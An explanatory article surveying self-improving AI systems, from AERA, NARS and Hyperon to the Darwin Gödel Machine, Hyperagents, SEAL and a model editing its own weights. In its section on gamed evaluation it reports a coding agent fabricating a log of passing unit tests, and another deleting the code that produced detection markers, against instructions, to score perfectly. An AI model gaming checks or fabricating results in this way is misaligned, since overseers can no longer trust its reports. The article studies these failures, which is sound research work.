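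Nivel and colleagues protected the motivations for safety, because a system that could rewrite them might escape its designers' constraints. They limited the rest of the design largely to avoid the Gödel machine's computationally demanding search for proofs, although Schmidhuber, who invented that machine, co-wrote the paper. They also thought its theory was too abstract to help find good rewrites. AERA makes very small changes and tests them through experience. A new model has little influence until it has built up a track record, and AERA deletes only models that have already performed badly.

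This means most individual mistakes do little harm, though Nivel and colleagues concede that the rewrites would be useless in an environment that was too deceptive. The argument also depends on the executive being locked, because if AERA could damage the code that scores its models, the damage might not show up in the scores.

They call the process recursive because better models help AERA choose which inputs to process, and those choices lead to better models. On Yampolskiy's scale it is closer to weak self-improvement, since the basic algorithm never changes.

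### Learning to interview by watching people

To test the design, Nivel and colleagues built a system called S1 and had it watch one person interview another over a simulated video link. Each person saw the other as an avatar behind a table of objects. S1 received their head and arm movements, the output of a speech recogniser, and the pitch and pauses of their voices. It then had to replace either the interviewer or the interviewee.

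S1 started with a small "seed" of knowledge. This included commands such as grabbing and pointing, models of what those commands do, some categories of sensory data, and a few top-level goals. One goal was to please the interviewer. S1 could detect that it had done so from a "thank you" or a new question. In the first experiment, the interviewer told the interviewee to move objects. In the second, the two discussed how to recycle the things on the table.

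| | Moving objects | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Five cubes and spheres | Six, including a glass bottle and a newspaper |
| Language | A fixed set of phrases | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Time spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

Nivel and colleagues say the observation took much longer because the sentences could combine in far more ways. S1 learned word order, when to speak, when to point, and what "it" referred to. It also watched an interviewer interrupt as the time limit approached. When S1 conducted the interview, the interviewee deliberately gave long answers, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1's models predicted that the interview would overrun, so it interrupted.

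This was impressive for 2013, but the test was narrow. S1 watched two of its developers and then talked to one of them. The researchers counted errors by inspecting videos of these sessions, so the zeros are weak evidence of how S1 would have done with strangers or on another subject. They also acknowledged that it was too early to tell whether the method would scale. Most importantly for self-optimisation, they had built functions that let AERA model and control its own operation at a higher level, but S1 learned its task without using them or changing how it learned.

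### NARS: open beliefs and fixed rules

AERA's working definition of intelligence comes from Pei Wang of Temple University, who designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS. *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) describes intelligence as adapting to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system in this position cannot be certain of anything it has learned, so none of NARS's beliefs are axioms, and new evidence can revise any of them.

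NARS represents its beliefs, questions and goals in a formal language, Narsese. According to Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, its inference rules and the routines that manage its resources are instead written in the programming language that implements the system, currently Java. NARS can revise any of its beliefs, but its conclusions cannot change this code.

Suppose NARS believes that robins are birds and that robins fly. The two beliefs share a term, as the premises of every NARS inference must, and the induction rule concludes that birds fly. Each belief has a frequency *f*, which is the share of the evidence that is positive, and a confidence *c*, which rises with the amount of evidence. With subscript 1 for "robins fly" and 2 for "robins are birds", the rule calculates the positive evidence *w*<sup>+</sup> and the total evidence *w* for the conclusion, and from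 these its frequency and confidence:

$$w^{+} = f_1 f_2 c_1 c_2 \qquad w = f_2 c_1 c_2 \qquad f = \frac{w^{+}}{w} \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

If both premises have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, *w* is 0.81. "Birds fly" then has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.45. When NARS learns about other birds, with the same confidence, it adds the new evidence to the old:

| Evidence | Frequency of "birds fly" | Confidence |
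|---|---|---|
| Robins fly | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Swans fly too | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Penguins do not | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The penguins lower the belief's frequency but raise its confidence, because NARS now has more evidence. NARS has changed the belief twice using the same formulas.

Wang regards the rules as valid because the premises provide evidence for the conclusion, whatever the subject. They make no claims about particular subjects, such as birds, that a counterexample could refute. He also values being able to justify each step on its own while the system combines the steps according to context as it runs. In 2007 he gave two further reasons for keeping the rules fixed. A system that modified its own rules would need higher-level rules for doing so, and those would have to be fixed, so complete self-modification is an illusion. He also thought that such changes were often dangerous, and that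 a system should make them only if it could not get the same effect by changing its beliefs.

The argument about higher-level rules shows that something has to stay fixed, but not that it must be the inference rules. In the Gödel machine, the hardware stays fixed and the program can replace its own proof searcher. The danger of changing the inference rules is a better reason to keep them fixed. A false belief loses support as contrary evidence comes in, but a faulty inference rule would distort how NARS weighs that evidence.

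### Hyperon: rules that can rewrite rules

OpenCog Hyperon, a framework for AGI that the researcher Ben Goertzel leads, puts far less out of reach. Its knowledge store, the Atomspace, is a network of nodes and links. As *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains, programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, are parts of the same network, so a program can edit another program, or itself, in the same way as it edits a fact:

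```
(= (closing-time) 18)
!(remove-atom &self (= (closing-time) 18))
!(add-atom &self (= (closing-time) 20))
```

The first line is a rule that gives the closing time as 18. The exclamation marks make the interpreter run the next two lines immediately, which deletes the rule and adds a new one. `&self` refers to the Atomspace that contains the program.

*Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes MeTTa as a language for writing both learning algorithms and the knowledge they produce. If a developer wrote NARS's induction rule in MeTTa, other MeTTa programs could change it. *ActPC-Chem* (2024), a proposal for a possible core of a Hyperon system, suggests "metarules" that would find and simplify needlessly complicated parts of the network. The system would make predictions, measure the errors, and rewrite the rules responsible. *ActPC-Chem*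 compares this with AERA, which also improves its models by checking their predictions, but notes that the general idea does not require AERA's specific choices about how rules are represented, run and learned.

Hyperon still needs an interpreter to run its rules, so it too has a core, though a smaller one. Because more of the system is open to change, it also has more ways to harm itself. MeTTa can express a disastrous rewrite as easily as a good one, and the system needs another way to tell them apart.

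### Whether a fixed core limits improvement

One objection to AERA and NARS is that they can learn only what their fixed, built-in learning procedures allow. AERA's formulas are linear, for example, so it has to approximate a curve by repeated linear steps. It learns only from surprises, does not experiment out of curiosity, and has difficulty with causes it cannot observe. Nivel and colleagues listed most of these limitations as gaps for researchers to fill. Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024) have since filled one by designing a mechanism that lets AERA generalise by analogy, which an AERA agent used to learn to handle objects with a simulated robot arm.

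NARS has developed in much the same way. Wang designs its logic in nine layers and writes that each adds rules "so as to increase the intelligence of the system". If he is right, NARS would benefit from being able to add good rules itself, but at present only a programmer can add them.

Defenders of a fixed core reply that what a system learns can determine much of how it solves problems. Wang's *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning* (2011) describes a system that can handle a task without following a predetermined algorithm. The rules govern each small step, but experience determines which steps the system takes and in what order. Two copies of NARS with different histories could therefore solve the same problem by different methods, one of them much better than the other. People likewise got from counting to calculus without changing how their neurons learn. A locked system can also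 run an improved program on top of the old one, which helps if the gain exceeds the overhead. Nivel and colleagues planned to reduce AERA's overhead by letting it compile well-tested chains of models into machine code, which would run faster but be more rigid.

This is a good reply for methods of solving problems, but it is less convincing for the procedure that decides what to believe. NARS might learn a statistical method that is more accurate than its induction rule, but it would still use the built-in formula to combine the results with its other beliefs. The designers chose the constant 1 in *w*/(*w* + 1), and a larger constant would make NARS slower to become confident about everything. NARS cannot change it, even if years of experience suggest that it draws conclusions too quickly. To get round this, it would have to build a second reasoner out of learned procedures and let that one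 make the decisions. Neither project has reported a system doing this.

NARS may eventually be able to change part of its core. Wang expects the logic to reach a finished form, but he thinks the control part, which allocates time and memory, can be refined indefinitely. He has suggested that NARS could use its own learned procedures to monitor and adjust this part. Even then, the comparison with people gives little reason to expect rapid improvement, since people took thousands of years to get from counting to calculus.

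### The projects in 2025 and 2026

None of these systems has nearly as wide a range of abilities as the frontier language models of 2026, but researchers still treat them as viable alternatives. Bennett (2025), for example, compares AERA, NARS and Hyperon with OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo.

AERA is still under development in Reykjavik, and the technology company Cisco has funded it since 2019. OpenAERA calls AERA the only implemented system for achieving bounded recursive self-improvement, but the project's public code is less complete than this suggests. OpenAERA's table of functions has no tick for learning from the unexpected achievement of an ordinary goal, which was one of the two triggers for learning in the 2013 design.

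NARS has an open-source version, OpenNARS. A workshop in Reykjavik in August 2025 brought together several projects based on it, according to *NARS Workshop* (2025). Wang says current development concentrates on the control mechanism and on input and output channels. Self-control is among the topics still under consideration.

The workshop was part of that year's AGI conference. There, Goertzel presented Hyperon as a practical path to AGI and beyond, and Tyler Cody proposed a "self-writing" learning system based on MeTTa, according to dblp's list of the proceedings, *18th AGI 2025*. The second volume, also listed by dblp, includes a paper by Robert Wray, James Kirk and Soar's co-creator John Laird on applying design patterns from cognitive architectures to agents built on large language models.

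## Agents that rewrite their own program: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

Agents built on large language models also have a fixed core, the model with its frozen weights, but the scaffold around it is ordinary code that a model able to program can edit. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent repeatedly edit its own scaffold, and kept the versions that still worked. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs proofs that Zhang and colleagues consider impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) makes each rewrite first and then measures its effect.

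### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run begins with one simple agent, a Python program built around a frozen model. The agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. The second tool can change a file only by overwriting all of it. This agent is the first entry in an archive that will hold its descendants.

Each cycle starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent that solves a share α of its test tasks and already has *n* working children gets the weight

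$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and the DGM picks parents at random in proportion to these weights. High scores help an agent's chances and existing children reduce them. For example, an agent that solves half its tasks and has three children has a weight of 0.125, while one that solves 40 per cent and has no children has a weight of 0.27. The weaker agent is about twice as likely to become the next parent.

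A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent from its code, the log of a task it failed, and the tests that a correct solution would have passed. o1 chooses one general improvement and describes it as a feature request. The parent carries out the request as an ordinary programming job on a copy of its own code, and the changed copy is the child.

The child now attempts ten benchmark tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts fifty more. Strong candidates on one of the two benchmarks attempt another 140. The DGM adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the main run, only 51.3 per cent of the children met this condition. Keeping the weaker ones helped, because the best agent's ancestors include two children that scored below their parents.

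The agent cannot change the model's weights, the benchmark, the diagnosis step, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent could in principle rewrite the archive code, or even the script that trains its model, since both are programs. They left this for future work because of the computing power it would require.

### What the agents gained

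The DGM ran on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, while Polyglot contains smaller exercises in six programming languages. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent. A second run raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The changes responsible were simple enough for a competent programmer to add in an afternoon. The agents learned to view part of a file and to replace a single passage in it. They also made several attempts at a task, had a model choose the best, and kept a record of what had already failed.

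Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version without self-improvement, the starting agent writes every change, so the better agents never modify themselves. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, so most of the improvement did not require self-improvement in the strict sense. But its progress tapered off early, while the full DGM kept improving. Some of the full DGM's advantage may come from extra computation, since its run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the version without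 self-improvement and the version without an archive. The SWE-bench result is from a single run. On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which makes luck an unlikely explanation for the gap there.

Another possibility is that the agents had merely adapted to the quirks of one model. To check this, Zhang and colleagues put other models into the finished scaffolds:

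| Scaffold evolved on | Model put into it | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper takes all four rows as evidence that the improvements generalise. The SWE-bench rows support this, but the Polyglot gains of just over one point barely do. Transfer between benchmarks was similarly uneven. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly matching the one evolved there, but the Polyglot scaffold scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

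Later work has far surpassed these scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, noticed that the DGM bases each change on a single failed task and uses the rest of its archive only to rank agents. Their version can also show the agent its attempts at several tasks, so that it can look for a recurring fault, or show it how an agent from another line of descent attempted the same task. This method raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent by changing only its scaffold. The same scaffold scored 96.9 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

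### Agents that gamed their evaluation

When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool call and its results instead of using the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, describes an agent that made up a log of successful unit tests. The agent later read the log as part of its input and continued as though its changes had passed the tests.

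Zhang and colleagues tried to get the DGM to fix this. The scaffold attached special markers to each real tool call in the log. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call, so a checking function lowered the agent's score when it found them. Over 150 cycles, one agent legitimately reached 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions, which left the checking function with nothing to detect.

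The agent could not access or see the checking function, but the function relied on markers produced by code that the agent could edit. Locking an evaluator is therefore not enough if its evidence passes through code that the system can edit. Hiding the checks helped a little, since agents gamed them this way more often when they could read them. In the main runs, Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes and found no hard-coded answers, even though o1 had seen the private tests. They caught the deleted markers because the archive preserves every change.

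### Hyperagents: making the improvement step editable

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent which gets better at its tasks also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for coding, because modifying the agent is a coding task. The assumption fails for a task such as writing poetry, since an agent could get better at it without getting better at editing Python. Even for coding, the step that decides what to change in the agent stays as its designers wrote it.

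In March 2026, Jenny Zhang and a partly new team removed this assumption in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They define a hyperagent as one editable program with two parts, a task agent that does the tasks and a meta agent that modifies the program, including its own code. There is no longer a separate diagnosis step. A single sentence instructs the first meta agent to modify any part of the codebase, and it can see earlier versions' results and the number of cycles left. It can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the way it decides on improvements. It cannot change the weights, the evaluator, the task data or the number of cycles, and in the main experiments it also cannot change how parents are chosen.

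On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The more informative tests were outside coding. In one, the agent had to predict whether conferences accepted or rejected AI research papers. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on walking, and the final test was to get the robot's body as high as possible, which is best done by jumping. The scores are medians of five runs on held-out tasks, except for the starting agent and the human designs:

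| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a locked meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with its diagnosis step rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zero scores on paper review make the gains look larger than they are. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning to use the right one. The lead over the hand-adapted DGM is also not statistically significant. The editable improvement step did clearly save people the work of adapting the DGM to each new subject.

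The meta agents built tools for their own job without being told to. They wrote code to track scores from one version to the next and gave themselves a memory for notes. In one note, they wrote that version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer so far but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced, and they proposed combining the two. In another, they wrote that version 66 had overcorrected and was accepting 94 per cent of papers.

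To test whether such tools made the agents better at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and gave it 50 cycles to produce a better grader. The evolved meta agents raised the score from 0.0 to 0.630. The original meta agent typically made no progress, and neither did those from the hand-adapted DGM. Transferring only the meta agent produced a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent.

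This is the best evidence from either project that a system became better at improving, as well as better at its tasks. But the advantage seems to be mostly speed. Given 200 cycles and an unlocked meta agent, a run that started from scratch reached 0.610, compared with 0.640 for one that started with evolved hyperagents, and the difference was not significant. Progress in all of these experiments levelled off within a few hundred cycles, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be the reason.

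A side experiment also let the agents change how parents were chosen. In every run, they soon replaced the initial random choice with versions of a standard formula that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. Average scores on the two tasks were 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they give no sign that the agents' rules improved on the human-designed one.

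### Why the evaluator stays fixed

Most self-improving systems cannot change their evaluator, which is usually simple. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of 45 such systems improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The program that makes the improvements is also nearly always fixed, which makes Hyperagents unusual.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted the field by what improves and who confirms the improvement. The improvement may be to the system's behaviour in use (393 papers), its weights through training (340), its evaluator (318) or the research process itself (139). The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. For confirmation, a person may review every change, people may audit the results of an automatic check, or the system may generate, check and apply its changes with no human review.

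The survey distinguishes bounded refinement from open-ended improvement. The DGM fits the first category because it is evaluated against a fixed external benchmark. Hyperagents is harder to classify because it changes the mechanism it uses to improve itself but is still evaluated against an external standard.

Chen and colleagues found that systems improve more when they have stronger evaluators, which they rank in four levels:

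1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, never accept a false result.
2. Tests and benchmarks are reliable but incomplete, since a faulty program may pass every test.
3. Learned judges, such as a model that grades essays, are limited by their own competence, and a system can learn to please them.
4. A model's own confidence is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game.

A model that judges its own work tends to give high marks to the mistakes it is most confident about. The survey describes an experiment in which models criticised their own answers for ten rounds without any outside check, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55 per cent. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restart progress.

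Chen and colleagues describe the link between evaluators and improvement as a qualitative pattern, which they did not measure. One person classified the papers, and 74 per cent of them date from 2026, so few have had time to be replicated. Subject matter may also explain part of the pattern, because strong evaluators are mostly available in coding and mathematics, where models have had plenty of practice. A reliable evaluator is not sufficient either. The survey cites a study in which a model trained on code with dependable pass-or-fail rewards improved for a while before its performance collapsed, sometimes to nearly zero.

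A fixed benchmark also eventually stops being useful, because agents solve nearly all of it or find ways to game it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets part of the evaluator evolve. The system develops coding agents alongside code reviewers that grade their work. One reviewer grades the agents' work for a set period, while rivals try to predict whether programmers accepted or rejected each patch in a labelled collection. If a rival does better than the current reviewer, it takes over, and the system deletes any scores that depended on the old one. The labels and the code that scores the reviewers stay locked.

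They tested this with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Scaffold | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| Evolved with a fixed evaluator | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Evolved with changing reviewers | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The changing reviewers helped considerably at low effort, but at high effort the gain over the standard scaffold was only 2.7 points. Also at high effort, the scaffold evolved with a fixed evaluator did slightly worse than the standard one.

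### Whether this counts as self-optimisation

A system like Hyperagents can edit nearly everything except its weights and its evaluator. It can reasonably be called self-optimising, because it changes its own code, the changes make it better at its tasks, and the scaffold is as much a part of the agent as the model is. The Qwen model's score on Polyglot nearly doubled without any change to its weights. Some part of every system also has to stay fixed. Even the Gödel machine cannot rewrite the rules its hardware follows, and *Hyperagents* makes the same point about execution environments and objectives.

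The case against calling this complete self-modification is that the underlying model does most of the reasoning and never changes. Zhang and colleagues, the separate group who applied Kleene's theorem to self-modification, classify the DGM and nearly all similar systems as weak self-improvement, one of Yampolskiy's levels. They argue that these systems depend on outside benchmarks to keep improving, and that complete self-modification of a language model would have to include its parameters. The DGM's designers concede that the underlying model limits what their system can do.

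The objection that the evaluator is locked is the weaker of these, because a system can still improve without being able to change how it is scored. Improvement is always relative to some standard, and a system that could rewrite the standard could get a perfect score by lowering it. The agent that deleted the markers did more or less this.

The locked weights are a more serious limit, but their importance depends on how much a better scaffold can add. A better scaffold added over 40 points for a small model on Polyglot but under three for GPT-6 Astra at high effort on DeepSWE. This comparison is only suggestive, because the benchmarks and methods differ and a model that already scores 83 per cent has less room to improve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models can manage with simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but they expect advanced tools and external memory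 to remain essential for more complex work. If the first AGI systems are built around very strong models, they could optimise themselves by editing their scaffolds, but they might soon run out of large gains. A system called SIA already updates its scaffold and weights together. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2*, its developers report that this works better than changing the scaffold alone.

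## Language models whose weights do not change in use

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its model's weights, and nearly every language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Developers set the weights during training, which works by correcting the model's predictions.

The training program has the model predict the next word of a text and measures the error *L*. For each weight *w*, it works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a small step in that direction:

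$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η sets the size of the step. When somebody uses the finished model, the computer only makes the prediction. It doesn't measure an error or change the weights.

### How a frozen model adapts

Suppose a baker tells an assistant that a "half batch" means 40 rolls. When she asks for three half batches later in the conversation, the model correctly works out that she needs 120 rolls, because the scaffold includes the whole conversation in the input for each answer. If she starts a new conversation the next day, the definition is no longer in the input, so the model can't work out the number. If the scaffold had saved the definition in a note and added it to the new prompt, the model would have answered correctly until somebody deleted the note. The weights stay the same throughout, which is why S&P Global (2026) describes this kind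 of learning as "conditioning on the prompt".

Deleting a note also removes any lesson it recorded from past mistakes, so the model may repeat them. But it is useful to be able to delete a note that is wrong. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

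*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that context and stored memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), however, compressing a model's past context made it more efficient without making it much better at learning new tasks. A stored note can easily tell a model what a half batch is, but it is less likely to make the model fluent in a language it has barely seen.

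### Why developers freeze the weights

The cheapest way to serve many customers is to run one model for all of them. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so separate copies for a thousand customers would need 54 terabytes. Sharing also saves time, because a processor can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for many customers' answers.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids much of this cost. It leaves a weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

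$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 weights, less than 1 per cent as many. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and reports that Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with adapters. It also says the method works only for small updates.

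Safety testing gives developers another reason to keep a model fixed, because the results apply to the weights that were tested. The Oxford article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less often. After six months, its safety report no longer describes the model in use. This can happen without an attack, because the same weights encode the assistant's safety training and everything else it learns.

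*In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls "loss of certification" the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews and integration tests that all apply to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the file that its developer shipped, but reviewers would still have to test any behaviour that changed as a result.

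New training can also erase old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A network stores many skills in the same weights, so an update that reduces the error on new examples can increase it on old ones. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes continual learning as a service, cites earlier research in which larger language models forgot more.

Companies also guard the weights of their commercial models, because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying or train away its safeguards. This secrecy keeps customers from changing the weights, and it gives the company a reason to deny the model's own agents access to them, since an agent that can read the weights might leak them. It doesn't explain why the company itself would keep the weights fixed. Most experiments on weight changes use open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download.

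### SEAL: a model that writes its own training examples

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a model decide what to train on. Their system, SEAL, learns through two nested loops:

1. The model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which contains training examples or settings for a training run.
2. An ordinary training program applies the self-edit, using LoRA, to produce an updated model.
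3. The updated model takes a test. If it does better than before, the self-edit earns a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.
4. After many such trials, the training program trains the model on the self-edits that earned a reward, so that it writes more like them.

One test was whether a model could absorb facts from short encyclopaedia passages in a dataset called SQuAD. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, read each passage and listed its implications. From a sentence such as "The museum opened in 1972 in a former tram depot", it might write that the building is older than the museum. After training on the passage and these statements, it answered questions without seeing the passage:

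| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications from the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications from SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. Training the model to write implications with SEAL raised its score in the single-passage test by 7.3 points, putting it above the score achieved with examples from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Two rounds of this training were enough to pass GPT-4.1, and each further round added less.

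The other test used visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The very small model Llama-3.2-1B chose how to make more training examples from these pairs, for instance by rotating or reflecting them, and how fast and how long to train. After practice, 72.5 per cent of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before practice. The model solved none of the puzzles when it only saw the examples in its prompt. The test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5 per cent is 29 out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also chosen puzzles that the model could solve with the right training, and a configuration designed by people solved all of them.

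They then gave the model a series of passages, updating it after each one and retesting it on the earlier ones. Its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell, though they did not collapse. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent forgetting. It was also slow, because each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to test. Every passage also needed questions with known answers.

In SEAL, the model can only supply data and settings for a fixed update procedure. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rebuilds the scaffold, but it keeps the same restriction. The researchers also provide the tests that determine the rewards.

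### Learning without forgetting

The best results on forgetting in 2026 came from having a model teach itself. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, made use of the fact that models do much better with a worked example in the prompt. On one test of choosing software tools, their model solved 42 per cent of the tasks without an example and all of them with a suitable one. Their method trains the model without the example to behave as it does with it:

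$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

Here *x* is the question, *c* is the example, and each π gives the probabilities of the model's possible answers. *D<sub>KL</sub>* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Training reduces this difference, though a close variant of the measure worked better in practice. The model is trained on answers it wrote itself, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it to copy somebody else's wording. This keeps the updated model closer to the original, which seems to be why it forgets less.

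The model learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning one after another, and kept each skill while it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell once it began training on another. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught it about natural disasters that had happened after its original training:

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
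| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Frozen model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might be "Which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025?", which doesn't name a disaster. The frozen model still did best on such questions, but somebody has to find the right article for each one, and the model has to process it every time.

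Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on a model's ability to learn from examples, so it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model but seven points better with a 14-billion-weight one. The test covered a sequence of only three skills, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains. A related method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) taught a model a coding task with less loss of its other abilities than a standard reinforcement-learning method caused.

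Forgetting may also be less complete than it looks. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models twenty facts in sequence. Even when a model stopped using an earlier fact, it sometimes still assigned that fact a higher probability than it would have without the training.

### A model that edits its weights directly

In all of these experiments, a training program calculates the changes to the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed that program and gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights through Python, along with its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to test an edit or inspect its internal activity. The software blocked gradients, so the model had to work out every change itself.

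In one session the model noticed that 80.5 per cent of its answers had hit the length limit, although 96 per cent of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction *u* that separated them. It then slightly weakened this direction in two matrices of an early layer:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

On 490 new problems, with eight attempts at each, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent. In eight later sessions, software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of one type and increased accuracy by 6.6 points.

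Each session started from the original weights rather than building on earlier sessions, so the steady rise that Fan and colleagues report may be partly due to the chance order of the edits. The best edit also reduced the number of answers cut off by the length limit, so much of the gain may have come from finishing solutions that the model could already work out. A higher limit might have recovered some of the same answers, but with more computation per answer.

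Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to their weights, which broke them, and the 9-billion model submitted its edit anyway, cutting its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. All the models could read and write their weights, but only the largest used its measurements well enough to benefit.

Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model by filling eight rows of one matrix with noise. The undamaged model traced the fault to that matrix and limited the extreme values in it and in 19 other matrices. This raised the damaged copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original model. Making the change only in the faulty matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0 per cent.

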